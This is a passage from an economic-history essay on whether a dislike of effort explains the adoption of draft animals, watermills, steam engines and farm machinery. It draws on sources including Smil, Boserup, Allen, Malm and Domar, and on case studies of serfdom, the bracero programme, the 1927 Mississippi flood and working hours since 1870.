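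It depends even more on the work staying the same. Suppose the peasant with a discount factor of 0.99, who was right not to build the pipe, acquires some cattle, and carrying water with the pail now takes 200 minutes a day instead of 20. If the pipe can still deliver all the water for one minute's attention a day, it saves 199 minutes a day, which is worth 19,701 minutes now. Building the pipe takes 12,000 minutes, so the peasant should now build it, even with the same discount factor.

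## Replacing muscle with animals, water and coal

Once Böhm-Bawerk's peasant has laid the pipe, gravity carries the water for him. Most hand tools spare effort in a more limited way. A sharp axe wastes less of each stroke, and pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a load. Smil (2017), in *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels*, describes a set of pulleys with which a worker can raise a 200-kilogram stone by pulling only as hard as a 25-kilogram load would require. But the worker has to haul in 80 metres of rope to lift the stone ten metres. An eighth of the force over eight times the distance is the same amount of work, and friction adds a little more. To do less work, the worker needs another source of energy.

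The number of people an outside source of energy can replace depends on its power, the amount of work it does each second. Power is measured in watts, and lifting an apple one metre every second takes about one watt. According to Smil, most men can sustain 75 to 120 watts of useful work. The table assumes 75 watts.

| Source of power | Sustained power in watts | Workers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 75 | 1 |
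| Ox | 300 | 4 |
| Strong horse | 750 | 10 |
| Watermill, about 1700 | 4,000 | 53 |
| Newcomen steam engine, 1715 | 6,000 | 80 |
| Watt steam engine, about 1800 | 20,000 | 267 |

Smil's figures for the ox and the watermill are upper limits for ordinary animals and average mills. The best oxen could exceed 500 watts, according to *World History and Energy* (Smil, 2004), which also gives the figure for Watt's engines. The Newcomen figure comes from a 1715 agreement, quoted by Hughes, to supply a colliery with an engine that could raise 200 hogsheads of water an hour from a depth of fifty yards. If a hogshead held about 238 litres, the engine lifted 13 kilograms of water through 46 metres every second, which takes just under 6,000 watts.

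These comparisons leave out the work people still have to do, such as feeding the ox, digging the coal, clearing the mill channel, steering the plough or stoking the fire. In the break-even rule, this recurring work counts towards the effort of each use. An ox complicates the calculation because people must also feed it on days when there is nothing to plough.

### Ploughing with oxen

A strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand, but only about 65 with a pair of oxen, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. Other estimates vary widely. According to Smil's article, oxen work about four times as fast as someone with a hoe. *The Farming-Inequality Nexus* (Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles, 2019) estimates that a farmer with an ox team could do the work of 2 to 15 hoe-farmers, depending on the soil, the terrain and, above all, the animals.

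Oxen reduce human work but greatly increase the total work done. In a comparison reproduced by Totten (2005), growing a hectare of maize with hoes took 165 horsepower-hours, all of them human. With an ox-drawn plough it took 500, of which people supplied about 50. Human work fell by about 70% while the total tripled. These figures are rough, but they illustrate how little a farmer who wants to minimise their own effort needs to care about energy efficiency.

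Feeding draft animals can take a lot of land. In the 1890s, a dozen powerful American horses ate about 18 tonnes of oats and maize a year, according to a passage from Smil quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Replacing diesel tractors with horses or oxen*. Growing their feed took about 15 hectares, when the average American farm had about 20 hectares of cropland. Most farms kept far fewer animals, but in 1910 about a fifth of American farmland still went to feeding them. Oxen need less cropland because they can live largely on grass from land unsuitable for crops.

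Suppose that feeding and looking after a pair of oxen takes an hour a day, or 365 hours a year (an invented figure). On one hectare, the farmer would spend 365 hours on the oxen and 65 on ploughing, which is 30 hours more than tilling the field by hand. On two hectares, the oxen would reduce the year's work from 800 hours to 495. They save effort only above about 1.1 hectares, because the work of keeping them is fixed while the work they save grows with the area.

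Bogaard and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain how some households came to farm much more land than others. In their model, a team of oxen adds nothing to the harvest of a tiny plot and more to that of a larger one, but keeping the team takes the same resources each year whatever the size of the plot. Above a certain area it is worth keeping one team, and above a larger area two. A household that already has oxen gains more from an extra hectare than a neighbour with a hoe does, so it may trade for the neighbour's land or take it.

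But the model holds labour constant and calculates how much more the farmer can produce, so the farmer in it isn't trying to work less. In the invented example, a farmer who only wanted to till two hectares would save 305 hours by getting oxen and have no use for more land. One who was still willing to work 800 hours could till 6.7 hectares. That farmer, like the gardener who piped five vegetable beds, is using the saving to produce more, but would need more labour at harvest because the oxen can't reap. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that people who had given up their land may have supplied the extra labour as tenants or employees.

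To test the connection with inequality, the researchers estimated differences in wealth at 39 archaeological sites in western Asia and Europe, using evidence such as house sizes and grave goods. They also judged whether labour or land mainly limited farming at each site, partly from the weeds that grew among the crops and chemical traces in the preserved grain. Wealth was considerably more unequal where land was the limit. Most of the land-limited sites were also later, but the difference remained when they allowed for a trend over time, and when they looked only at a 1,300-year period in which both kinds of farming were common.

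This is good evidence that land-limited farming and inequality went together. Bogaard and colleagues call their account of the transition a conjecture and accept that political power may have come first. The University of Oxford's *New analysis of archaeological data reveals how agriculture and governance have shaped wealth inequality* reports, for example, that the palace at Bronze Age Knossos in Crete lent plough oxen to share-croppers. The oxen saved the share-croppers a great deal of digging, but they owed part of their crop. Samuel Bowles has compared the ploughs to robots, and according to the Stone Centre, the researchers are asking whether robots and AI might affect inequality similarly.

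### More intensive farming and longer hours

In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued instead that farmers usually adopt more intensive methods, such as ploughing, because a growing population leaves them too little land for the old ones. The new methods, she argued, often mean longer hours.

In the least intensive system Boserup described, farmers burn a patch of forest, plant in the ash for a year or two and then leave the trees to grow back for about twenty years. The fire does most of the clearing, and the ash fertilises the soil. There are few weeds, so a digging stick is enough. When there are more people to feed, farmers return to each patch sooner. Grass and weeds replace the trees, and the soil needs hoeing, then ploughing, and eventually manure and perhaps irrigation. This more intensive farming produces more food per hectare but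 may produce less per hour of work.

On this view, the plough saves labour only compared with hoeing the same grassy field. Suppose a family once fed itself with 600 hours of work a year by burning forest. The family's grandchildren have no forest left to burn and would need 1,500 hours with hoes. If oxen reduce this to 1,000, they save 500 hours, but the grandchildren still work 400 hours more than their grandparents did.

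Smil agrees that people got less food per unit of energy they spent as they moved from foraging to settled farming, but the same land could support many more people. Most foraging societies had well under 0.1 people per square kilometre, whereas the earliest settled farmers in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China had 100 to 200 per square kilometre of cultivated land. The evidence on working hours is less clear. In Kraft and colleagues' sample, small-scale farmers spent slightly less time on subsistence than hunter-gatherers did, but such farmers are a poor test of what happens when people begin to plough, irrigate and harvest twice a year.

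If Boserup is right, dislike of effort mostly slows expansion. Farmers may know about a more productive method for generations and sensibly refuse to use it, because the old one feeds them with less work. They switch when the population grows. Population growth, unlike dislike of effort, also explains why tasks keep increasing after each improvement.

### The watermill and the grinding women

For most of history, grinding grain by hand was a daily chore that often fell to women. In a poem from the first century BCE, the Greek poet Antipater of Thessalonica made the earliest known literary reference to a watermill. He tells the women at the millstone to sleep past cockcrow, because the goddess Ceres has given their work to the water nymphs. He compares the result to the life of the first men, who enjoyed the fruits of the earth "without fatigue".

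The power of falling water is the mass that falls each second, multiplied by the height of the fall and by 9.8, the strength of gravity. If 400 kilograms of water a second fall three metres onto a wheel, they can supply at most 400 × 3 × 9.8, or nearly 12,000 watts. A heavy wooden wheel would have delivered less than 4,000 watts, and a well-made metal one in the nineteenth century more than 9,000. Unlike an animal, a stream doesn't need to be fed, but someone has to dig the channel, build a dam or pond if the flow is irregular, and keep the outlet free of silt.

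Smil estimates that a small watermill with fewer than ten workers could grind enough flour in a ten-hour day for about 3,500 people. Grinding the same amount by hand would have taken at least 250 workers.

Yet mills spread slowly. Smil estimates that, even on generous assumptions, water supplied less than 1% as much useful mechanical energy in the Roman Empire as people and animals did. He thinks cheap slave labour slowed their spread. If so, people who could afford a mill often had little reason to spare those who did the grinding. By 1086, southern and eastern England had 5,624 mills, about one for every 350 people. Medieval lords often required their tenants to use the lord's mill and pay a fee, so the mills that saved tenants labour also earned the lords income.

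People used waterpower not only to make old chores easier but also to blow air into blast furnaces, saw stone and hammer iron, often more powerfully and steadily than muscles could have. In 1795 an American inventor patented water-powered machinery that made 200,000 nails a day, far more than anyone would have made by hand. Over the next fifty years the price of nails fell by nearly 90%.

### Engines and horses at the pithead

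Deep coal mines flood, and before steam engines many owners used horses to pump or haul out the water. In the engine that Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712, steam filled a cylinder below a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end raised the pump rods.

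The colliery engine in Hughes's 1715 agreement rented for £300 a year. Matching its 6,000 watts day and night would have taken 24 strong horses, working eight at a time in eight-hour shifts, so the rent came to £12.50 a year for each horse replaced. Leaving aside the coal, the engine was cheaper if keeping a horse, with its share of a driver's wages, cost more than that, as it may well have done in some places. John Desaguliers, who wrote about the engine in the 1740s, reported that horses had been costing the owners of Griff colliery in Warwickshire £900 a year.

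Griff later installed Newcomen engines, which burned 14.8% of the colliery's coal output over twelve months in 1728 and 1729, according to White (1970), in *Men and Mining in Warwickshire*. This expense was tolerable mainly because the engines stood next to the pit. White cites an estimate that the price of coal doubled with every two miles it travelled by road.

Newcomen's engine was far less energy-efficient than a horse or a person. Muscles turn 20 to 25% of the energy in food into motion, whereas even in 1780 the best steam engines converted less than 2% of the energy in coal. But an agent that wants to avoid effort cares about how much work it takes to get the fuel. The engineer John Smeaton found that Watt's improved engine burned 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, half as much as his own best Newcomen engine, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018). A man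 working at 75 watts for ten hours does almost exactly one horsepower-hour of work, so 17.6 pounds of coal in a good Newcomen engine could replace a day of human lifting.

Suppose one worker could dig half a ton of coal and bring it to the surface in a day. The real figure depended on the mine. Burning the coal in that engine would do about 64 days of a worker's lifting, and burning it in Watt's engine would do about 127. Building and maintaining the engine would use up some of the gain, as would carting the coal away from the mine.

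Steam engines still needed labour, some of it hard and some of it expensive. *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* (Rolt and Allen, 1977) describes an engine at Austhorpe that is said to have burned out four boilers in four years. An early engraving of another engine shows the stoker, and its key lists a little bench for the men to rest on "when they are weary".

Coal also removed a limit that fodder had imposed. Doubling the number of horses at a colliery took roughly twice as much land to feed them, but an engine's fuel came from underground. Land had limited iron production too. In the early eighteenth century, a typical English blast furnace burned charcoal from about 2,000 hectares of managed woodland to make 300 tons of iron a year. Smil calculates that a million tons a year would have required at least a quarter of the British Isles. Using coke, which is made from coal, Britain passed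 that output in the mid-1830s. Accumulation based on oxen would stop once the grass ran out, so the argument from laziness needs energy sources that can grow as coal did.

### The boy and the string

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith credited one of the steam engine's greatest improvements to "a boy who wanted to save his own labour". On the first engines, Smith wrote, a boy had to open and shut a valve each time the piston rose or fell. In Smith's story, one boy who preferred to play with his friends tied a string from the valve handle to another part of the machine, which then worked the valve for him.

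The story is probably wrong about the first engines. Rolt and Allen think people worked the valves by hand only during Newcomen's experiments before 1712, although they cannot prove it. From then on, pegs in a rod hanging from the beam opened and closed the steam valve as the rod moved up and down.

The valve for the cold water was more complicated, because the early boilers could not make steam fast enough. If the cold water came in too soon, the engine used up its steam and stopped. Newcomen added a catch that held the valve shut and was connected to a float in a pipe on top of the boiler. When enough steam had built up, the float rose and lifted the catch. The float was called the "buoy", which may have helped create the legend of the boy.

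Rolt and Allen nevertheless think there probably was a boy. Better boilers produced so much steam that the float stayed up, and the catch no longer held. To keep the engine running, someone had to wedge the float out of the way and lift the catch by hand at every stroke. A boy with this job would have stood next to a rod that moved up and down at the right times, and could have connected it to the catch with a nail and cord. One early engine made 15 strokes a minute by hand and only 12 automatically, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, so there was a reason to prefer hand control for a time. The rest of this reconstruction is conjecture.

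Even if the story is true, the boy gained from the string only while his employer let him play. An employer who noticed could have given him another task, or dismissed him and kept the string. People who do a tedious job have a good reason to find an easier way, but this risk may also lead them to keep it quiet.

### Why Britain adopted coal-powered machines

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British employers took up machines because labour was expensive and coal was cheap. Suppose that an engine does the work of ten people, burns a ton of coal a day and costs five shillings a day in rent and upkeep. Where workers earn one shilling a day and coal costs four shillings a ton, the engine costs nine shillings and the workers ten. Where workers earn half a shilling and coal costs twelve, the engine costs seventeen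 and the workers five. The same invention is worth using in the first place and useless in the second. (These prices are invented, but the comparison is the core of Allen's argument.)

Several historians think that Allen overestimated British wages. Jane Humphries objected in 2013 that he relied too heavily on men's pay, when many textile workers were women and children, who earned much less. She and Benjamin Schneider later collected evidence on the pay of hand spinners and found it low, which counts against the claim that inventors mechanised spinning to save expensive labour. Judy Stephenson examined the accounts of London building projects and found that historians had mistaken contractors' rates for workers' wages. She estimated that the workers received 20 to 30% less than those rates. Allen has defended his figures, and the dispute continues.

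How much this matters depends on the price of coal. If wages in the first example are a quarter lower, the workers cost seven and a half shillings and the nine-shilling engine is no longer worth using. But if the engine stands at a pithead where coal costs one shilling, it costs six shillings a day and is still cheaper than the workers. The criticism therefore weakens Allen's account of spinning machines more than his account of mine pumps, for which cheap coal may have been enough.

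Neither side's explanation in this debate depends on people wanting to avoid effort. In Allen's account, employers minimise costs, and a worker's exhaustion matters only if it raises wages. It sometimes does, since people may demand more pay for unpleasant work, but wages also depend on skill and on what other jobs are available. Where people have to accept very low pay, employers have little reason to buy machines, however much the workers dislike the work.

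Andreas Malm, a scholar of human ecology, argued in *Fossil Capital* (2016) that British cotton mill owners switched to steam, even though waterpower was cheaper, mainly because it gave them more control over labour. A water-powered mill had to stand beside a suitable river, often far from any town, so the owner had to attract workers and house them. If they went on strike or left, replacements were hard to find. A steam-powered mill could stand in a town full of people looking for work. River flow also varied, and once the law began to limit working hours, owners could no longer make up for a dry week by running the mill late.

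Waterpower remained competitive for a long time in the United States. In New England in the mid-1850s, steam power still cost about three times as much as water, according to Smil, and waterwheels did more work than steam engines across the country until the late 1860s. British mill owners, then, plausibly had reasons other than the price of energy for adopting steam. But an owner might have moved to a town for its customers, suppliers and mechanics, without wanting to discipline workers. Malm's account also fits the first engines poorly, because they stood at mines and often replaced horses.

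Malm's account is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the argument from laziness. If he is right, owners chose a more expensive source of energy partly because it helped them get more work out of other people. Describing this as a way to save themselves the effort of recruiting and bargaining would stretch laziness to cover almost any wish to be in charge. Smil also notes that the first phases of industrialisation increased the demand for human labour, from heavy work in coal mines to many tedious tasks in manufacturing.

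A dislike of effort can explain why someone would tie up a valve or welcome a watermill in place of a hand mill. It seems to have been a minor motive for the spread of steam, because the people who bought the engines usually hadn't been doing the physical work the engines replaced.

### Energy per person

World coal production grew about a hundredfold during the nineteenth century, from roughly 10 million tons a year, according to The Globalist's *The History of Energy Since 10,000 B.C.* By Smil's figures, the average person's annual supply of commercial energy grew from 14 to about 60 gigajoules over the twentieth century, equivalent to a rise in continuous power from 440 to about 1,900 watts. The population nearly quadrupled, so the total supply grew about sixteenfold. Engines and furnaces also wasted less, and Smil estimates that by 2000 the world had at least 25 times as much useful energy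 as in 1900.

Much of the average 1,900 watts used per person heats buildings and melts metal, which muscles could not have done, and a large part is still lost before it does useful work. Dividing the total by a worker's 75 watts, which gives about 25 workers per person, therefore overstates how much human labour it replaces. Energy use is also very unequal. In 2000 the richest tenth of the world's population used about 45% of the energy, and the poorest half only about 10%.

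Some modern uses do replace particular kinds of human work. In nineteenth-century India, boys and men pulled cords to swing large cloth fans above people who could afford to pay them. An electric fan does this for a few dozen watts. If people had only wanted to spare those workers, they would have installed as many electric fans as there had been cloth ones. They installed vastly more, and later added air conditioning. (How much of a saving gets used up in this way is the subject of the research on rebound.)

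With data centres, people also buy outside energy to do mental work. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure averages about six watts per person worldwide. Much of that electricity ran ordinary services such as websites, storage and video, so the share that replaced human thinking was smaller.

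A machine's power in watts is a poor guide to how much thinking it can replace. Lifting water takes a minimum amount of energy, whether steam or muscle does it, so we can work out from an engine's power how many workers it replaces. Mental work has no comparable minimum that we could use to work out how many clerks a machine replaces from the electricity it uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet a pocket calculator can do a long division with a tiny fraction of the energy a person would use. To find out how much mental effort a data centre saves, we would have to know which tasks it does, how much human checking they still need, and whether anyone would otherwise have done them.

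## Getting other people to do the work

Böhm-Bawerk's peasant could have sent someone else to the spring for water instead of making a pail. This would have saved the peasant even more walking than the pail did, but the helper would have had to do the walking and would have needed a reason to do it.

A peasant can pay someone to help with the work, but the wage may leave the peasant with little. If there is plenty of empty land, the helper could start a farm instead, and won't work for less than that farm would bring in. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, used this difficulty to explain why some societies have forced people to work the land.

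### Free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work

In a 1970 journal article, the MIT economist Evsey Domar claimed that any two of the following can exist together, but never all three: land that anyone may take up and farm, peasants who may leave, and landowners who live off an estate without working on it.

Suppose that a family can harvest 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 40 to survive. In the simplest version of the argument, land is equally good everywhere and never runs out, so a family can harvest 100 sacks wherever it settles.

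If both the land and the peasants are free, a family that can grow 100 sacks on empty land won't work for a landowner who offers 90, and a landowner who offers 100 keeps nothing. Nobody can live on rent, so the country fills with family farms. Domar's example is the American North in the colonial period and the nineteenth century. In practice, someone with livestock and cleared fields could pay a worker as much as he would make on empty land and still profit. But as long as it was cheap to start a farm, a good worker could save up and leave.

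Now suppose a government wants a class of landowners and gives them all the land. As long as the peasants can move, the landowners compete for them and bid their share up towards 100 sacks, because land is plentiful and labour is scarce. The landowners can keep a large surplus only if the government forbids the peasants to leave. Then they can allow each family 40 sacks and take the other 60. This is how Domar explains serfdom in Russia and slavery in the American South.

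Free peasants and non-working landowners can coexist once land is scarce. An extra family on a crowded estate might add only 45 sacks to the harvest, and could earn no more elsewhere. The landowner can therefore hire families for 45 sacks each. If the average family produces 70, the landowner keeps 25 per family without forcing anyone to stay. Western Europe around 1300 was roughly in this position.

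In the argument from laziness, other people's labour is one more way to save effort, like using an ox or water power. Domar's argument suggests that few people can get others to work for them unless they control something those others need or can stop them from leaving. Those who do so also gain power over the people who work for them.

### Evidence for and against Domar

Domar acknowledged that the idea was not new. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had argued in *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1900) that slavery and serfdom occur only where resources are open to everyone, and had tested this against extensive anthropological and historical evidence. Domar thought that Nieboer had ignored the role of government. Where land is free, farmers will be free too unless somebody has the power to stop them from leaving, and serfdom can outlast the labour shortage that led to it.

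Russia is the best example of landholders restricting peasants' movement to keep their labour. From the late fifteenth century, the Muscovite state fought long wars against its neighbours and could not pay for its armies out of taxes. Instead, it gave soldiers estates and expected the peasants there to support them. But from 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better land, and peasants left central Russia in large numbers. Great lords lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers could not match these offers, so they pressed the government to restrict peasants' movement. Russian peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs by about 1650.

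The Russian landowners were "non-working" only in that they did not farm. The state wanted them as cavalry, so Russian serfdom is poor evidence that a wish for leisure drives people to dominate others. It does show what a class that lives off other people's work may have to do to keep those workers.

The Black Death is the hardest case for Domar. After 1348 it killed a large part of England's population and left much more land for each survivor, so landowners had good reason to tighten serfdom. But serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that the hypothesis was of little value here and suggested that the landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He also considered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers. But England's legal wool exports, including cloth, fell from 12 million pounds in 1350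 to 8.7 million in 1400, so a boom in sheep seems unlikely.

Other historians drew the opposite conclusion from the plague. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that scarce labour weakened serfdom because peasants could find vacant farms and work in towns. Robert Brenner rejected both explanations in 1976 because population had fallen in both eastern and western Europe, yet serfdom grew stronger in the east and declined in the west.

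When workers are scarce, a lord probably gains more by holding on to them, and they probably gain more by escaping. To separate these effects from differences between governments, Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie compared 11,349 serf villages within Bohemia in 1757. They found that lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker. This supports Domar's model for a society where serfdom already existed. Whether landowners can impose serfdom in the first place depends on politics, which the model takes as given.

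### When owners keep forced labour

Domar showed that forced labour can persist even if free people work better, although economists once assumed that this difference would end it. Suppose a free worker produces 100 a year and is paid 70, while an enslaved worker produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. Freeing the enslaved worker would raise the owner's output by 20 but labour costs by 40, so the owner has no financial reason to do it, even though the country as a whole would produce more.

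Better tools don't reliably change this, because they may raise free workers' wages as much as their output. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, greatly reduced the tedious work of separating cotton fibre from seed. It also made slavery much more profitable, since planters could sell far more cotton if they had people to grow and pick it.

Domar argues that population growth is a more certain way for forced labour to end, at least where technology doesn't improve. If population growth pushes wages down until they barely keep a worker alive, a free worker costs hardly more than an enslaved one, and owning people becomes pointless for anyone who owns the land.

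### The end of the Bracero programme

If cheap labour and machines are alternative ways of getting a job done, employers who lose the labour should turn to machines. The end of the bracero programme in the United States came close to testing this. Under agreements that began in 1942, Mexican labourers known as braceros worked on American farms, usually for between six weeks and six months. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy's administration made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962, and President Johnson's ended the programme on 31 December 1964, mainly to improve wages and employment for American farm workers.

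Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected figures on braceros from government archives and compared 46 states by the share of their seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. Their model predicted that, if farmers changed nothing else, wages would rise by about 12% in a state where that share was 30%. If farmers only adjusted how much of their existing kind of equipment they used, the predicted rise was about 3%. The estimated effect on wages was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out both predictions. Farms in the most affected states also hired no more Americans than they otherwise would have, although those states had lost roughly a third of their hired seasonal labour.

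Unauthorised Mexican workers do not seem to have filled the gap immediately. More than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning home, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

Farmers who could buy machines bought them, and many of the others grew less. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available in California since the late 1950s, but in 1963 about 60 machines picked only 1% of the state's industrial crop, according to de la Peña (2013). The share picked by machine rose from 20% in 1965 to 70% in 1966 and reached 99.9% by 1970, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*. Ohio, where tomato growers had hardly used braceros, saw no such jump. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries or lettuce, and production of these crops fell substantially and stayed down in the states that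 had relied on braceros.

Growers do not seem to have let the programme end because they no longer needed it, which would have made the timing misleading. Members of Congress from the states that used braceros went on supporting it, and the sharp fall in support came from the other states.

The machines also needed a tougher tomato variety that came off the stem easily, which plant breeders at the University of California, Davis, were developing along with the harvester. By 1963, according to UC Davis' *tomato harvester*, growers feared losing 80% of their cheap pickers and pinned their hopes on the two inventions.

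Inventors responded as well. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counted 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing that mentioned any of 16 crops between 1948 and 1985. The share of seasonal work done by foreigners had ranged from 2% in tobacco to 55% in lettuce. For each additional percentage point of foreign labour, a crop's patents rose by about 3.3% after 1964 relative to other crops. A crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher gained roughly 70% more patents, or nearly three a year on top of an average of four. The increase began almost at once, so some of the inventions must have been nearly ready, but it lasted for at least 15 years. It was large for harvesting, which needed the most labour, but there was no increase for working the soil, which needed little.

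San suggests that if AI makes labour more plentiful or reduces wages, it may also weaken the incentive to develop more AI, which could slow automation. This would matter less if companies expected AI to do things that no available worker could do.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In the Mississippi Delta, white planters grew cotton with Black labourers and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Tractors could have cut the work of planting and cultivation by about 30%, but planters hardly used them because they still needed people to pick the cotton by hand. Planters often engaged these workers for the whole year to be sure of having them at harvest, so a machine that saved the workers a month's labour in spring might save the planter very little.

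In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) followed 163 counties from 1900 to 1970 and compared those that had flooded with others in the same state. By 1930 the Black share of the population in flooded counties had fallen by 14% relative to the rest, and it remained lower for decades. The value of farm machinery had recovered to about its expected level by 1930, and by 1940 it was 46 to 81% higher than in similar counties that had not flooded, depending on which geographical differences the economists allowed for.

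The destruction of old equipment alone probably does not explain why flooded farms modernised, because the gap between them and other farms kept growing. If it did, the gap should have opened at once and closed as the other farms replaced their equipment. Farmers also began by replacing their mules. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at 243 counties at various distances from other large southern rivers that had not flooded in this way, and those closest to the rivers showed no similar change.

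Planters tried hard to avoid this modernisation. Refugee camps held 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and local planters effectively controlled the camps. Guards forced people to work on the levees or on planters' farms, and beat those they caught leaving. Will Percy, a planter's son who ran one of the camps, made people work without pay and wear labourers' tags to get food. After a policeman killed a Black man there, Percy told a Black congregation that their "sinful, shameful laziness" was to blame, because they had refused to work without pay.

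### Whose effort the machine saves

As with most steam engines, the person who chooses the machine in these cases is usually not the person whose work it replaces. Böhm-Bawerk's peasant is both, so every minute the pipe saves is a reason to build it. The owner of a large tomato farm may never have picked tomatoes for a living. Almost nobody used the harvester in 1963, but most growers did in 1966. Picking tomatoes was presumably just as hard on the back in both years, but the growers' access to cheap labour had changed.

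Landowners do not seem to have welcomed mechanisation. In states that had used braceros, farm values fell where the affected crops were important, and did not recover. If planters had thought mechanising would be profitable, we would expect land values to have risen immediately after the flood, but they did not. A landowner with plenty of workers has already escaped the physical labour, and finding, buying and learning to manage machines is extra trouble. The landowner's own laziness is therefore as likely to delay mechanisation as to cause it.

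Replacing people's work can also leave them worse off, even when the work was unpleasant. The tomato harvester displaced thousands of mostly Mexican-American farm workers and led to a lawsuit against the University of California. Bruce Hartsough, who chaired the university's agricultural engineering department, said in UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* that the harvester almost halved harvesting costs, and that the resulting growth in tomato farming created more jobs than the machine destroyed. The university helped invent the harvester, so we might want a more independent estimate. The new jobs, such as those in trucking and canning, may not have gone to the people who lost their old ones. *No Hands Touch the Land*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, reports that electronic sorters on the harvesters replaced another 5,000 workers in 1976, and that those who still found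 work took a pay cut of 25 cents an hour.

An AI system might likewise reduce its own computation by handing a task to another system that uses more. The claim that an agent "minimises effort" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whose effort we are counting.

### Wages as the price of other people's effort

Someone defending the argument from laziness could reply that workers' dislike of effort still gives their employer a reason to save labour, because it raises wages. People want payment largely because they would rather be doing something else. If nobody minded picking tomatoes, growers could hire pickers for almost nothing and would have no reason to buy a harvester.

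There is much truth in this, but wages also depend on what other work people can get. Braceros may have disliked stooping in the sun as much as any American did, but accepted the pay because they would have earned less in Mexico. The pickers who remained after they left had better alternatives. Growers who bought harvesters were avoiding the higher wages these pickers would have wanted, even though the work had not become more disagreeable.

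Coercion weakens the link much further. Suppose nobody will willingly hoe for less than five pence an hour, and a machine costing 300 pence would save 100 hours of hoeing. An employer who has to persuade people would pay 500 pence for the work, so he buys the machine. A lord who can forbid people to leave might spend only two pence an hour on their food and supervision. The hoeing then costs him 200 pence, so he doesn't buy the machine. The workers dislike hoeing just as much in both cases, but only the employer has to pay them enough to agree to do it.

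The Delta was somewhere in between. In Hornbeck and Naidu's model, a Black worker's wage in the Delta equals the northern wage minus the cost of moving and the value of a planter's protection from white violence. If the northern wage were ten dollars a week, protection were worth two and moving cost the equivalent of one, a planter could pay seven. The three-dollar difference comes from the danger of living without a protector and the difficulty of leaving, not from how tiring the work is. The flood reduced both amounts, because the abuses in the camps destroyed trust in the planters' protection, and many people had already had to leave home. If each fell to 50 cents, the planter would have to pay nine dollars, and a tractor might become worth buying.

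People forced to work can still act on their dislike of it in ways that hurt the owner. They work slowly, break tools and run away, as Russian serfs often did. In principle, this could lead an owner to buy machines or start paying wages. But the owner can also hire more overseers or ask the government to return runaways, and will do so if that is cheaper. In that case, the workers' aversion to effort leads the owner to acquire more power over them instead of better tools.

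## What happens to the effort that is saved

If people wanted only to work less, every better tool would shorten the working day. The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected something close to this. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off and might work three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in this way partly because he thought people were so used to working that most would be discontented without any.

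The forecast assumed no important wars or population growth. It also depended on a distinction between two kinds of need. Keynes called a need absolute if we feel it whatever other people have, and relative if satisfying it makes us feel superior to them. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn to other things. But he conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

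### Working hours since 1870

People took some of the gain as rest. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, estimated annual working hours in eleven European countries, Australia, Canada and the United States. The average fell by 48% between 1870 and 2000.

| Year | Average of 14 countries | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,131 | 2,755 | 3,284 | 3,096 |
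| 1913 | 2,750 | 2,656 | 2,723 | 2,900 |
| 1929 | 2,230 | 2,257 | 2,128 | 2,316 |
| 1950 | 2,132 | 2,112 | 2,372 | 2,008 |
| 2000 | 1,627 | 1,653 | 1,463 | 1,878 |

The figures before 1950 cover full-time production workers outside farming, and the later ones cover all workers, including part-timers. For Denmark, the two methods differ by 17 hours in 1950 but by 161 in 2000, so some of the later fall in hours probably comes from the growth of part-time work.

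Just over a third of the total fall in working hours happened between 1913 and 1929. Better machines are unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. After the First World War, workers had more political influence, and the new International Labour Organization urged countries to adopt a standard working day. Belgium had already begun to pass laws shortening the working week after it gave all men the vote in 1893. Most employees cannot go home once they have earned enough, so their wish for rest may have little effect until they can vote or bargain for shorter hours.

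After 1950 German workers cut their hours by 38% and American workers by less than 7%, although both countries grew much richer. Germans' longer holidays account for almost half of the gap that had opened by 2000, when they had 42.5 days off a year and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns point out that European unions pressed governments for shorter hours, while American unions stopped campaigning for them as their members accumulated consumer goods. They also think inequality played a part, since people may work longer to keep up with richer neighbours.

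Machinery that saves labour on each product can still lengthen the working year. Before the First World War, firms that had invested heavily in equipment were under pressure to run it on as many days as possible, which may partly explain why workers in North America and Australia had fewer days off than Europeans.

### How much of the gain became leisure

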